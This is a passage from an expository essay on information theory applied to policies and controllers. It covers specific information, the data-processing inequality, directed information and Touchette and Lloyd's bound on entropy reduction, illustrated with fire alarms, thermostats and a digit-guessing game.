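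The mutual information is an average of two very different values of the pointwise information, log2 [P(x|a)/P(x)]. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire goes from 1/1,024 to 1, which gives log2 1,024 = 10 bits. When the alarm is silent, the probability of no fire goes from 1,023/1,024 to 1, which gives 0.0014 bits. The average is small because the alarm rarely sounds.

This alarm's silence carries so little information only because everyone expects it. The worm *C. elegans* has a sensory neuron that responds when the concentration of a chemical rises but not when it falls. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit* points out that the neuron's inactivity is also informative, because it rules out a rise, which is half of the possibilities. If rises and falls were equally likely and the neuron made no errors, its silence would carry a full bit.

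### Actions that leave an onlooker less certain

Ice forms on a town's roads on one morning in ten. The town sends out a salt truck on every icy morning and, to be safe, on one in nine of the mornings without ice. The truck goes out on 20 percent of mornings, half of them icy. A resident who sees no truck can be sure there is no ice, but one who sees the truck goes from 90 percent confidence that the roads are clear to 50 percent. The entropy of the resident's belief rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, a change in information of −0.53 bits.

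The average is still positive. The truck stays in on 80 percent of mornings, and observing this removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty. On the other 20 percent, uncertainty rises by 0.531 bits, so the mutual information is 0.8 × 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.531 = 0.27 bits. Mutual information is an average over actions and can't be negative, but observing a single action can still increase uncertainty.

William Bialek's lectures *Thinking about the brain* (2002) give an example in which new data leave an experimenter knowing less than before, because they show that all the earlier measurements had larger errors than anyone thought. In *A Note About Negative Information*, the psychologist Todd Gureckis says he once claimed publicly that information gain can't be negative, although one of his own papers included a negative case. He traces the confusion to terminology, since information theorists use "information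 gain" for the average over observations, while statisticians and cognitive scientists often use it for the result of a single observation. Gureckis quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who noted in 1956 that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure.

Neuroscientists need a measure for single observations, because they want to know how much one response of a neuron conveys about what an animal sees or hears. There are two natural candidates, which in the notation for policies are

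specific surprise of a = Σ P(x|a) log2 [P(x|a) / P(x)]

specific information of a = H(X) − H(X|A = a)

Specific surprise is an action's pointwise information, averaged over the states that could have led to it. It measures how far the action shifts the onlooker's probabilities, and it is never negative. Specific information measures how much more certain the onlooker becomes, so it is negative when the action leaves the onlooker less certain. The average of either measure over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, is the mutual information.

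| Action | Share of days | Pointwise information (bits) | Specific surprise (bits) | Specific information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Alarm is silent | 1,023 in 1,024 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| Truck goes out | 20% | 2.32 if there is ice, −0.85 if not | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Truck stays in | 80% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, argued against specific surprise, the definition then in common use, because its values don't add up over successive observations. They proved that specific information is the only definition whose values do. Suppose two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, report on the toss of a fair coin. If the first reports heads and the second reports tails, the listener is back at even odds. The specific surprise is 0.53 bits for the first report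 and 0.74 bits for the second, which add up to 1.27 bits, but it is zero for the two reports taken together. The specific information is +0.53 bits for the first report and −0.53 bits for the second, which add up to the correct total of zero.

The drawback of additivity is that specific information gives the sounding alarm and the silent alarm the same 0.011 bits, because the onlooker was almost certain to begin with and either one leaves the onlooker certain. Specific surprise is a better measure of how important the news of a fire is. DeWeese and Meister say that the two definitions measure very different things.

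Specific information also gives strange results for individual states. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) measures how clearly a neuron's response identifies each stimulus by averaging the specific information of the responses that the stimulus produces. The truck always goes out when there is ice, so the average for icy mornings is just the specific information of the truck going out, which is −0.53 bits. Yet the town has never missed an icy morning, and most people would say that it knows about the ice. The value is negative because of the false alarms, which leave a resident who sees the truck unsure whether there is ice.

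### Facts that never vary

If X has only one possible value, H(X) is zero. Mutual information can't exceed H(X), so no policy can have information about a constant. The players in the guessing game may all know that a matching entry produces 00000, but this rule is the same in every round. Their entries therefore can't have mutual information with it, and knowledge of fixed laws needs a different measure.

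Bialek remarks that the limit H(X) seldom matters in practice, because the world usually offers more possibilities than anyone can find out about. He makes an exception for experiments that test a nervous system with highly simplified signals. The limit would also matter if we tested the player who copies all five digits on only four equally likely strings. The result would be 2 bits, because the test allows no more. The player who sees two digits would get the same result, provided the four strings differ in their first two digits. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, guard against this in their simulations of neurons by keeping the mutual information below the entropy of the stimulus.

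### Whose probabilities

The 2 bits of the player who sees two digits depend on how the computer draws the strings. If the first digit is 1 nine times in ten and the other digits are still fair, the same player, following the same rule, has 0.47 + 1 = 1.47 bits of mutual information with the string. If every string begins with the digits 10, the player has 0 bits. Bialek similarly points out that the entropy of a gas is a property of the distribution from which the gas's microscopic state comes, not of the gas itself.

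It therefore matters whose distribution P(x) is. Mutual information describes how a policy behaves in its environment only if P(x) is the frequency with which the states actually occur. For it to describe what an observer learns from the action, P(x) must instead be what the observer believes about the state beforehand. An observer testing whether a policy is sighted sees both the state and the action, and so needs no prior beliefs about the state. The weight of evidence from one trial can be written log2 [P(a|x)/P(a)], which depends only on the policy and on how often it takes each action. The expected evidence per trial still depends on how often the states occur.

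None of these distributions has to describe the policy's own expectations. A thermostat has no expectations about the temperature, and a human player's expectations may differ from the onlooker's. If the player has already heard that the string begins with 1, the player learns only 1 bit from seeing the first two digits, while an onlooker who hasn't heard this still learns 2 bits from the entry.

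When an observer's beliefs don't match the actual frequencies, even the average gain in certainty can be negative. Gureckis distinguishes the "subjective" average, which an observer calculates from their prior beliefs, from the "empirical" average over what really happens. Only the subjective average is sure not to be negative. Suppose ice forms on six mornings in ten during a harsh winter, but a resident still believes it forms on one in ten. The truck now goes out on about 64 percent of mornings, and each time it does, the resident becomes 0.53 bits less certain. The resident's subjective average gain is still +0.27 bits, but the empirical average is −0.18 bits.

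This resident is nevertheless better off for watching the truck. Before looking, the resident gives ice a probability of only 0.1, which is much too low, and the sight of the truck raises it to 0.5. In terms of pointwise information about what the roads are really like, the average gain is +1.41 bits. That average can't be negative for any prior belief, provided the onlooker is right about the policy. In any given state x, it equals

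Σ P(a|x) log2 [P(a|x) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often the onlooker expects each action. This is a relative entropy, which is never below zero. Less certainty can therefore go together with more accurate beliefs.

We can remove the dependence on P(x) by taking the highest mutual information the policy can reach under any distribution of states. For a communication channel, Shannon calls this maximum the capacity. The player who sees two digits has a capacity of 2 bits, and the perfect fire alarm has a capacity of 1 bit. Capacity is useful for comparing devices before deciding where to install them. It is a poor measure of how much the alarm knows about its building, because the alarm would reach 1 bit only if the building had a fire on half of all days.

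### How finely to describe the state

We also have to decide which states to distinguish. Suppose the temperature of a room is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 26 °C, and a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 °C. If we record the temperature in whole degrees, there are 16 states, so H(X) is 4 bits and H(X|A) is 3 bits. The entropies are 7.32 and 6.32 bits if we record it in tenths of a degree, and 13.97 and 12.97 bits in thousandths. Both grow without limit as the scale becomes finer, but their difference stays at 1 bit.

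Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, so it makes sense for continuous quantities even though entropy alone doesn't. Shannon reached the continuous case by dividing the range into ever smaller regions and taking the limit. Bialek adds that a continuous distribution has units, such as "per degree", which make its logarithm meaningless until the units cancel in the difference.

We should therefore be careful with statements about the proportion of a state that a policy knows, because the proportion depends on what the description of the state includes. The player who sees two digits knows 2 bits out of 5. If the description also includes ten fair coins unrelated to the game, the player still knows 2 bits, but out of 15, so the proportion falls from 40 percent to 13 percent.

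A description can also be too coarse. If we record only whether the room is below 14 °C, the thermostat's mutual information with the record is 0.31 bits, because the record groups together temperatures at which the thermostat acts differently.

For a policy with more than two actions, describing the environment more finely may keep raising the mutual information. A valve whose opening follows the temperature exactly has 4 bits of mutual information with the temperature in whole degrees and 7.32 bits in tenths, and the figure rises without limit as the scale gets finer. A real valve makes errors, and their size limits the mutual information. If the valve's opening corresponds to a temperature up to half a degree too high or too low, with all errors in that range equally likely, the mutual information levels off at about 4.05 bits however fine the scale is.

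Bialek notes that information theory requires a list of the possible answers in advance, so it can't measure the information in an answer that was previously unimaginable.

### Three ways to know two bits

Policies that know different things can have the same mutual information. The player who enters the first two digits followed by 111 is one of many players with 2 bits.

Another player sees the first digit. If it is 0, the player enters 01111. If it is 1, the player looks at two more digits and enters all three followed by 11. This player's entry gives the onlooker 1 bit half the time and 3 bits the other half, an average of 2 bits.

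A player with a poor view sees four digits but misreads each one 11 percent of the time, independently of the others. This player enters the four readings followed by 1. Each reading gives half a bit of information, so the total is again 2 bits, but no entry rules out any string. The player with the poor view matches the whole string in about 31 rounds out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the player who sees two digits perfectly. Min-entropy leakage would be different for these two players.

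The similarity between the three players appears only over many rounds. In 1,000 rounds, there are 2^5000 possible sequences of secret strings. A record of any one player's entries typically reduces the plausible sequences to about 2^3000, so an onlooker would need about 3,000 more bits to reconstruct every string. The record therefore provides about 2,000 bits, or two per round, and in this sense "the policy knows two bits" is literally true of all three players.

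In ordinary speech, though, knowing two things usually means knowing two particular things, with confidence and on every occasion, like the player who sees two digits perfectly and neither of the others. The ordinary sense also covers someone who knows very little on most days but is reliable in an emergency, like the fire alarm with its 0.011 bits. Mutual information combines the separate probabilities P(x|a) into a single average, so one has to look at the probabilities themselves to find out which facts a policy responds to, how reliably, and on which occasions.

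## Information sensed, held and shown in action

The mutual information I(X;A) is calculated from only the state and the action, not the steps between them. In the guessing game, a player has to see part of the string, remember it and then make an entry, and may lose information along the way. Suppose a player sees the first four digits, forgets the third and fourth before the computer asks for an entry, and enters the first digit followed by 1111. This player saw 4 bits, remembers 2 and shows 1 in the entry, so "the information the player uses" could mean any of these amounts.

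Let O be the observation the policy's sensor reports, and let M be the memory the policy still holds when it chooses its action. Then I(X;O) is the information sensed, I(X;M) the information held, and I(X;A) the information shown. Touchette and Lloyd start with a separate sensor and actuator but merge them into a single controller, so one quantity measures all three. In a note, they say that this amounts to connecting the sensor to the actuator by a noiseless channel, with a different action for every reading. Few real devices are built this way. A thermostat, for example, may read the temperature to a tenth of a degree but have only two switch positions.

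### The data-processing inequality

Suppose that each stage gets its information about the state only from the stage before it, so that the probabilities form a chain:

P(x, o, m, a) = P(x) P(o|x) P(m|o) P(a|m)

The data-processing inequality says that information about the state can then only shrink along the chain:

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ I(X;O)

The proof applies the chain rule for mutual information twice to the same quantity, the information that observation and memory together carry about the state:

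I(X;O,M) = I(X;O) + I(X;M|O)

I(X;O,M) = I(X;M) + I(X;O|M)

The memory comes from the observation alone, so it has nothing to add about the state for someone who already knows the observation, and I(X;M|O) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;O) = I(X;M) + I(X;O|M)

The last term can't be negative, so I(X;M) is at most I(X;O). The same argument with memory and action gives I(X;M) = I(X;A) + I(X;M|A), which proves the other half. Together, the two equations account for every bit that the sensor picked up:

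I(X;O) = I(X;A) + I(X;M|A) + I(X;O|M)

For the forgetful player, this gives 4 = 1 + 1 + 2. One bit appears in the entry, one stays in the player's memory, and the player has forgotten two.

Processing the sensor's output therefore can't add information about the state. A better program with the same sensor may choose better actions, but only by making better use of the information the sensor provides. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, applies the inequality to a controller that computes its control signals from noisy measurements, and concludes that the signals can't carry more information about the system than the measurements do.

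A memory can be much smaller than the observation without losing any information about the state. Suppose a sensor reads the same fair binary digit three times, and each reading has an independent 11 percent chance of being wrong. The three readings together carry 0.839 bits about the digit. A policy that remembers only how many of them were 1s keeps all 0.839 bits, because the order of the readings adds no information about the digit once the count is known. A policy that remembers only the majority value keeps 0.788 bits, because it can't distinguish a unanimous result from a two-to-one split. A memory loses information about the state only when it merges observations that imply different probabilities for the state.

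### What two buttons can show

Suppose the guessing game changes so that the player sees all five digits but can only press one of two buttons. The player senses 5 bits and may hold all of them, but can show at most 1 bit, because H(A) is the limit, as with the thermostat's two switch positions. How much the player shows depends on the rule for choosing a button. Pressing the left button when the string begins with 0 and the right button otherwise shows the full bit. Pressing the left button only for 00000 shows about 0.2 bits, because the player nearly always presses the right button.

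If a policy's actions show little information, that is therefore weak evidence that it has sensed little. If the string stays the same and the player may press once for each of its five digits, the presses together show all 5 bits. An onlooker who saw only the first press could not have told this player from one who could see only a single digit.

Both rules are deterministic, meaning that the player always presses the same button for the same string. For such policies H(A|X) is zero, and the formula I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X) reduces to

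I(X;A) = H(A)

All the variety in a deterministic policy's behavior is information about the state. An observer who knows that a thermostat is deterministic can measure its information without a thermometer, by recording how often the heating is on. If the heating is on 11 percent of the time, the thermostat has 0.5 bits of mutual information with the temperature. The observer needs another source to know that the thermostat is deterministic, because a switch that turned the heating on at random 11 percent of the time would produce the same record but have no information about the temperature.

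A noisy sensor spoils the equation even when the policy always responds to a given reading in the same way. If a sensor misreads a fair binary digit 11 percent of the time and the policy copies the reading, H(A) is 1 bit but I(X;A) is only half a bit. Touchette and Lloyd have a way of locating the rest. They represent the noise by a hidden variable Z, chosen so that the state and Z together determine what the controller does. Here Z says whether the sensor makes an error, and

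H(A) = I(X;A) + I(Z;A|X) = 0.5 + 0.5

Half of the variety in the actions comes from the digit and half from the sensor's mistakes.

A policy can also add its own noise. A player who remembers all five digits but has an 11 percent chance of changing each one before entering it holds 5 bits and shows 2.5. The entropy of the entries, H(A), is still 5 bits, but half of it now comes from chance. A randomized action never shows more about the state than the policy holds, and usually shows less. Some policies are designed to show less. In *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) design controllers that could observe a system's state exactly but add noise to the reading, because the task needs only part of the information.

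### A private coin

At the extreme, a policy can randomize so much that its actions show nothing about the state it has read, like the player who reads the whole string and then uses coin tosses to decide which digits to change. In the smallest example, X is a fair binary digit, K is a fair coin that only the policy sees, and the action is A = X XOR K. The policy senses and holds 1 bit, but I(X;A) = 0.

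For someone who can see the coin, the result is quite different:

I(X;A|K) = H(A|K) − H(A|X,K) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

I(X;A|K) gives credit for the reading, and it is never smaller than I(X;A) as long as the coin is independent of the state. These are reasons to prefer it. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft about agents that sense and act through limited interfaces, routinely conditions on an agent's private randomness for a different reason. He wants to avoid the opposite error, giving credit for private randomization "masquerading as discovery". For example, a player who tosses a coin for each digit produces entries with 5 bits of entropy, which could be mistaken for 5 bits of information. Conditioning on the coins reduces that entropy to zero.

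But conditioning on K makes the result depend on more than the policy P(A|X). The in-policy rules A = X XOR K and A = K both take each action with probability one half in either state, so they have the same P(A|X). Yet I(X;A|K) is 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second, which ignores X. I(X;A|K) describes the mechanism inside the policy, which we have to know to calculate it, whereas I(X;A) describes only behavior.

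However, the policy may later reveal its coin. Suppose it outputs X XOR K today and K tomorrow. Each action alone is independent of the digit X, but the two together determine it, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it. If we had stopped watching after the first action, we would have wrongly concluded that the policy had no information about the digit. A measurement of the information a policy shows therefore has to cover all its actions for as long as its private coins can still affect anything.

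By Lloyd's definition, a state can be a cause of an action even when the mutual information between them is zero. The definition requires only that variation in the cause produces correlated variation in the effect under some circumstances. X is therefore a cause of X XOR K, because the two are correlated when the coin K is held fixed. Zero mutual information rules out correlation only under the actual circumstances.

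### Barometers and timers

The measure can also err in the other direction, overstating what a policy knows by counting information about something it never observes. For example, a caretaker in a windowless basement might close the roof vents by remote control whenever the barometer is low, so that the closing of the vents is correlated with rain the caretaker never sees. Papineau (1978) uses the barometer as an example of two events that occur together although neither causes the other, because the falling needle and the rain are independent effects of an earlier fall in air pressure.

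If the pressure is low half of the time, it rains in 80 percent of the low-pressure periods and 20 percent of the others, and the barometer is right nine times in ten, then the vents are in the right position 74 percent of the time. The caretaker's action therefore has 0.17 bits of mutual information with the rain, even though neither the rain nor any signal from it has reached the basement.

The data-processing inequality still applies, because its proof needs only conditional independence at each link, whatever the direction of influence. The rain and the barometer are independent given the pressure. The pressure has 0.28 bits of mutual information with the rain and 0.53 bits with the barometer, both more than the caretaker's 0.17 bits. Conditioning on the pressure reduces the mutual information between the rain and the vents to zero.

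This may not be a mistake. The caretaker has evidence about the rain, and using it keeps the roof space drier. But the action doesn't respond to the rain itself. The vents would stay open if somebody hosed down the roof on a high-pressure day, and they would close under a clear sky if somebody pushed the needle down by hand.

A common cause can give even a device without a sensor mutual information with its environment. A street lamp on a timer comes on at six in the evening and goes off at six in the morning. Around the equinox, the lamp is on when it is dark and off when it is light, so at a randomly chosen moment its state has nearly 1 bit of mutual information with the darkness. A control engineer would call the lamp open-loop, like the toaster, but it is closed-loop by Touchette and Lloyd's definition. The common cause is the time of day, and conditioning on it removes the disagreement.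 At eight in the evening, the lamp is always on and it is always dark, so neither fact carries information about the other.

### Which way the influence runs

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;A) and I(A;X) are the same number. If a record shows a lamp lit exactly when a room is bright, which is half of the time, the mutual information between the lamp and the room is 1 bit. The lamp may light the room, or it may be a small indicator that comes on when a sensor detects daylight. The record, and therefore the mutual information, is the same in both cases. Lozano-Durán and Arranz argue that correlation lacks the direction and asymmetry needed to measure causation, and Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) make the same point about mutual information in *Directed Information*.

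Neither mutual information nor any other function of the joint distribution can show whether the state or the action came first, because any joint distribution of two variables can be written as P(x)P(a|x), as if the state came first, or as P(a)P(x|a), as if the action did. In *Causal Interpretations of Random Variables*, Massey (1996) treats a causal interpretation as a way of generating variables one after another, each by an experiment that uses only earlier results. He shows that the order is completely arbitrary.

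Mutual information doesn't show the direction of influence, so we have to get that from another source. Touchette and Lloyd draw an arrow from the state to the controller for closed-loop control and leave it out for open-loop control. We can infer the direction from what we know about the timing and wiring, or find it by intervening. If we switch the lamp on by hand at night and the room stays dark, the lamp was indicating the room's brightness rather than causing it.

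When a policy acts only once, the action comes after the state and can't have influenced it. Lloyd says that when two events are correlated, either one affects the other or they have a common cause in their past. So if I(X;A) is above zero in a single cycle, either the state influenced the action or something earlier influenced both. But when a policy acts repeatedly, the state at one step may result from its earlier actions.

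### A policy that remembers what it did

A lamp hangs in a locked room, and a guard outside has two buttons, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off when the guard arrives. The guard tosses a coin, presses "on" for heads and "off" for tails, and ten minutes later presses the same button again from memory. By then the lamp's state, X2, is whatever the first press, A1, made it, and the second press, A2, is a copy of the first. So X2 and A2 always agree, and

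I(X2;A2) = 1 bit

The guard has no sensor. Let O2 be what the guard observes before the second press. Then I(X2;O2) is zero, so the information shown is larger than the information sensed. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which applies when all the memory's information about the state comes from the sensor. The guard's memory got its bit from the coin, and the guard then put the same bit into the room.

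We might say the guard knows whether the lamp is on, but this knowledge didn't come from looking and isn't evidence that the guard can find out anything about the room. Similarly, one of Csaky's constructions is an agent that overwrites a variable and then predicts it perfectly, while its memory holds no information about the environment's hidden starting conditions.

When Touchette and Lloyd tried to extend their theory from a single action to continuous control, they found that I(X(t);C(t)) can't be treated as the information gathered between two moments separated by a short interval Δt. Getting a rate requires dividing by Δt, but I(X(t);C(t)) doesn't shrink as the interval does. By this calculation, a thermostat that always has 1 bit of mutual information with the temperature would gather 1 bit a minute if we sampled it every minute, 60 if we sampled it every second, and 60,000 if we sampled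 it every millisecond, even though the room is the same.

The definition of open-loop control also fails for a controller that works continuously. If such a controller acts purposefully, I(X(t);C(t)) must be above zero, because the controller's earlier actions partly determine the system's present state. Touchette and Lloyd also doubted that a result for controllers without memory could be extended to a continuous process at all.

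Their repair is to condition on the control history, which is everything the controller did up to the previous moment:

I(X(t); C(t) | C^(t−Δt))

This is the information that the controller's present state carries about the system, given all its earlier states. It excludes correlations that past control produced and includes only what the latest measurement added. Touchette and Lloyd can then redefine open-loop control as control in which this information arrives at a rate of zero.

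For the guard, the history is the first press:

I(X2;A2|A1) = H(A2|A1) − H(A2|X2,A1) = 0 − 0 = 0

An onlooker who saw the first press already knows what the second will be, so looking into the room wouldn't help to predict it. The measured information therefore falls from one bit to zero, as it should.

However, the history has to be complete. If the onlooker started watching at the second press, the lamp and the button would match every time, and the guard would seem to have a sensor.

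### Directed information

Conditioning on past actions is half of a more general idea. Tsur and colleagues trace it to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s began to describe communication as a dialogue in which each side has its own flow of information to the other, and who applied his theory to the behavior of two monkeys. James Massey gave the idea its present form in 1990. For a policy that acts T times, with the state at each step coming before the action, the directed information from states to actions is

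I(X^T → A^T) = Σ I(X^t; A_t | A^(t−1))

The sum runs over the steps t = 1 to T. X^t stands for all the states up to and including step t, and A^(t−1) stands for all the actions before step t. Each term measures how much knowing the states so far improves an observer's prediction of the action at step t, given that the observer already knows the earlier actions. With a single step, directed information equals I(X;A).

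Permuter (2008), in *Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information*, puts the corresponding yes-or-no test in terms of an agent that receives messages and acts. In the notation for policies, the actions don't depend on the states if

P(a_t | a^(t−1), x^t) = P(a_t | a^(t−1))

at every step. This is the definition of a blind policy with the past actions added on both sides, and directed information is zero exactly when it holds. A policy without a sensor always passes, however many private coins it tosses and remembers, because those coins can reach the environment only through the actions, and the condition already takes the actions into account.

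Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's formula, Massey's includes earlier states as well as the present one. The earlier states make no difference if an action depends only on the present state and past actions, but they matter when a policy responds late. Suppose a fair coin decides each day's weather independently, and a newspaper prints the previous day's weather. Each day's report has no mutual information with that day's weather, with or without conditioning on earlier reports, but it has 1 bit about the previous day's. Bania similarly criticizes a formula in Touchette's thesis, which sums I(X;A) over time steps, for leaving out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current control.

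The table compares four policies over ten steps. Three of them are guards at the locked room, and the third guard has a window.

| Policy | Sum of I(X_t;A_t) | The same sum, given past actions | Directed information | I(X^10;A^10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses one coin and presses the same button ten times | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a new coin before each press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Looks at the lamp and presses the button that matches it | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
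| Newspaper that prints yesterday's weather | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The last column is the mutual information between the entire sequence of states and the entire sequence of actions. It can't distinguish the newspaper, whose reports repeat the previous day's weather, from the guard who keeps tossing coins, whose lamp repeats the previous press. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't depend on which sequence copies the other.

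Bania uses this kind of mutual information, between all the states and all the controls, to define open-loop control. In his framework, controls are functions of measurements, but a measurement may be pure noise. A controller that used this noise in place of a coin toss would behave like the second guard and count as closed-loop.

The entire mutual information splits exactly into a part for each direction. The joint probability of all the states and actions is a product of factors P(x_t|x^(t−1),a^(t−1)) for the dynamics and P(a_t|a^(t−1),x^t) for the policy. If we divide it by P(x^T)P(a^T), written out step by step in the same way, and average the logarithm, we get

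I(X^T;A^T) = I(X^T → A^T) + Σ I(A^(t−1); X_t | X^(t−1))

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this a conservation law and credit it to Massey and Massey. Tanaka and colleagues interpret the first term as the flow of information through the policy and the second as the flow through the controlled system. For the guard who keeps tossing coins, the equation is 9 = 0 + 9, and for the newspaper, it is 9 = 9 + 0. Directed information therefore lies between zero and the mutual information, and reaches the upper limit when the actions have no effect on later states.

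Abel and colleagues use the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions to measure plasticity, or how far the agent's experience can shape what it does. The directed information from actions to observations, maximized over the ways the agent could act, is called empowerment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts that empowerment was first defined in 2005 as a channel capacity for agents that carry out a fixed sequence of actions, and that directed information replaced mutual information in 2011 so that the definition would also fit agents that respond to feedback.

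Massey's definition requires a record that starts at the first step. Abel and colleagues extend it to any later interval by conditioning on everything that happened before it. They do this because an early event may determine both a later state and a later action, making the two correlated even though no information flows between them. An onlooker who arrives in time for the guard's second press has this problem, and can solve it by finding out about the first press.

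Directed information also restores the data-processing inequality. For entire sequences, the ordinary version fails, since the guard who keeps tossing coins observes nothing and yet has 9 bits of mutual information with the lamp. Tanaka and colleagues prove a version that holds under feedback:

I(X^T → A^T) ≤ Σ I(X^t; O_t | O^(t−1), A^(t−1))

In their setting, O_t is a string of binary digits that a sensor sends to a distant controller at step t. The right-hand side can't exceed the average number of digits sent over all the steps. If the sensor sends one digit per step, the directed information from states to actions is at most one bit per step, no matter how strongly the controller's actions shape the states. According to Csaky, if everything that connects an agent's actions with its observations has to pass through an interface that can carry b bits in total, the directed information in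 both directions together can't exceed b bits.

In continuous time, the result depends on how finely we divide the record into steps. If we combine the guard's two presses into one long step, with both states of the lamp on one side and both presses on the other, the formula gives 1 bit, because combining them discards the fact that the first press came before the second state. With two separate steps, it gives zero. *Directed Information, Causal Estimation, and Communication in Continuous Time* (2011) shows that dividing the record more finely never raises the value, and defines directed information in continuous time as the greatest lower bound over all divisions.

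Tsur and colleagues call directed information an effective way to detect which of two sequences causes the other, but warn that it is hard to work with because each term may depend on a long history. As in the barometer example, a common cause can also make it misleading, because conditioning on the history removes only the common causes that were recorded. If we follow the caretaker in the basement over many independent spells of weather, the directed information from the rain to the vents is 0.17 bits per spell, and it falls to zero only if we also record the air pressure and condition on it.

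## What a bit of knowledge can buy

For a policy that acts once, Touchette and Lloyd proved a theorem that connects the information in its actions with what those actions can achieve. They measured achievement by how much more predictable the outcome is than the state was, H(X) − H(Y). The theorem puts a limit on this reduction in entropy:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve under the same dynamics, from any starting distribution of the state. It accounts for dynamics that make the outcome predictable on their own, such as those of a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. A policy needs at least one bit of information about the state for each bit of reduction beyond B. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call feedback control essentially a "zero sum game".

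They chose entropy because a controller can't hold a system in a definite state without limiting its entropy. They didn't claim that low entropy is enough, since a controller that always brings about the same wrong outcome also reduces the entropy to zero.

### The proof

Touchette and Lloyd first show that a blind policy gains nothing by randomizing. Uncertainty about which action the policy took can only add to the uncertainty about the outcome, so some fixed action always does at least as well. To find B, it is therefore enough to consider fixed actions.

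Now take a sighted policy, and consider only the occasions on which it chooses a particular action a. On those occasions it works like a blind policy that always takes action a and faces P(x|a) instead of P(x). No blind policy can do better than B, so

H(X|A = a) − H(Y|A = a) ≤ B

This is true of every action, and therefore of the average over actions:

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Learning the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Putting H(Y) in its place can only make the left side smaller:

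H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B

Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's original proof, in their 2000 letter, used a conservation law instead. They enlarged the system to include the controller and its surroundings, so that the total entropy stayed constant, and then tracked how much moved between the parts. The later proof has the advantage of showing where a policy can fall short of the limit.

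### The guessing game with zero to five digits

In the guessing game, B is 1 bit. A fixed entry merges at most two strings into one, so someone who sees the output has at most two possible strings to choose between, and the entry has removed at most 1 bit. It would remove the full bit only if the computer drew just 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, and the player always entered 11111.

Suppose that all 32 strings are equally likely and that a player sees the first k digits and enters them followed by 1s. The entry matches 2^k of the 32 strings. For k below 5, the output is 00000 for these strings and also for 00000 itself, so

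H(Y) = 5 − [(2^k + 1)/32] × log2(2^k + 1)

With all five digits, the output is always 00000 and its entropy is zero.

| Digits seen (= bits of mutual information) | Outcome entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Gain from the last digit (bits) | Limit on the reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4 |
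| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.83 | 6 |

The first digit reduces the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, while the fifth reduces it by 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction. A player with four digits could have reduced the entropy by up to 5 bits but managed only 2.17, so the fifth digit could add much more than one bit.

The returns increase because each new digit doubles the number of strings the player matches, and all matched strings lead to the same output. The returns also depend on which information the player gets. Suppose another player sees the whole string in 80 percent of rounds, chosen at random, and enters 11111 in the others. This player's policy has 3.91 bits of mutual information with the string, slightly less than that of the player who always sees four digits, but its outcome entropy is 1.62 bits, compared with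 2.83 for the four-digit player.

### Inferring information from results

The theorem also works in reverse, as a lower bound on information:

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − B

An observer who knows the rules of the game and how often each string and each output occurs can apply this bound without seeing any entries. If the outcome entropy is 2.83 bits, the policy must have at least 5 − 2.83 − 1 = 1.17 bits of mutual information with the string, so it can't be blind. This doesn't settle whether the policy must also have a model of the game. If the outcome entropy is 4.11 bits, the bound is below zero and the observer learns nothing, even though the player in the table had three bits.

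The bound of 1.17 bits is true but weak, since the player who produced this result had 4 bits. Of the 2.83-bit difference, 1.89 bits remain in the output. When this player fails to match, the output is the secret string, and its first four digits reveal the entry. The proof loses this information when it replaces H(Y|A) with H(Y), and the loss equals I(Y;A), the mutual information between outcome and action. The other 0.94 bits are missing because the proof assumes that every action could remove as much as B, which is 1 bit, while this player's entries remove only 0.06 bits on average. The average is low because the entries usually turn two possible strings into two possible outputs.

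An observer who can also see the entries can add I(Y;A) back and raise the bound to 3.06 bits. But someone with a record of both strings and entries could calculate I(X;A) directly.

Changing the starting distribution is often more practical. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the starting entropy is 4 bits, and the player who sees four digits matches every time. The reduction is then 4 bits, and the bound rises to 3.

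Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy reduction it achieves over blind control, divided by I(X;A). Their standard example of full efficiency has a state of 0 or 1 and two actions, one that leaves the state alone and one that flips it. A fixed action only relabels the states, so blind control removes no entropy. A controller that reads a fair binary digit and flips it when it is 1 always produces 0, so it uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. They also prove, more generally, that if every action removes the same amount of entropy, whether the controller uses it blindly or not, the controller is fully efficient exactly when the outcome is independent of the action, so that I(Y;A) = 0.

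### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

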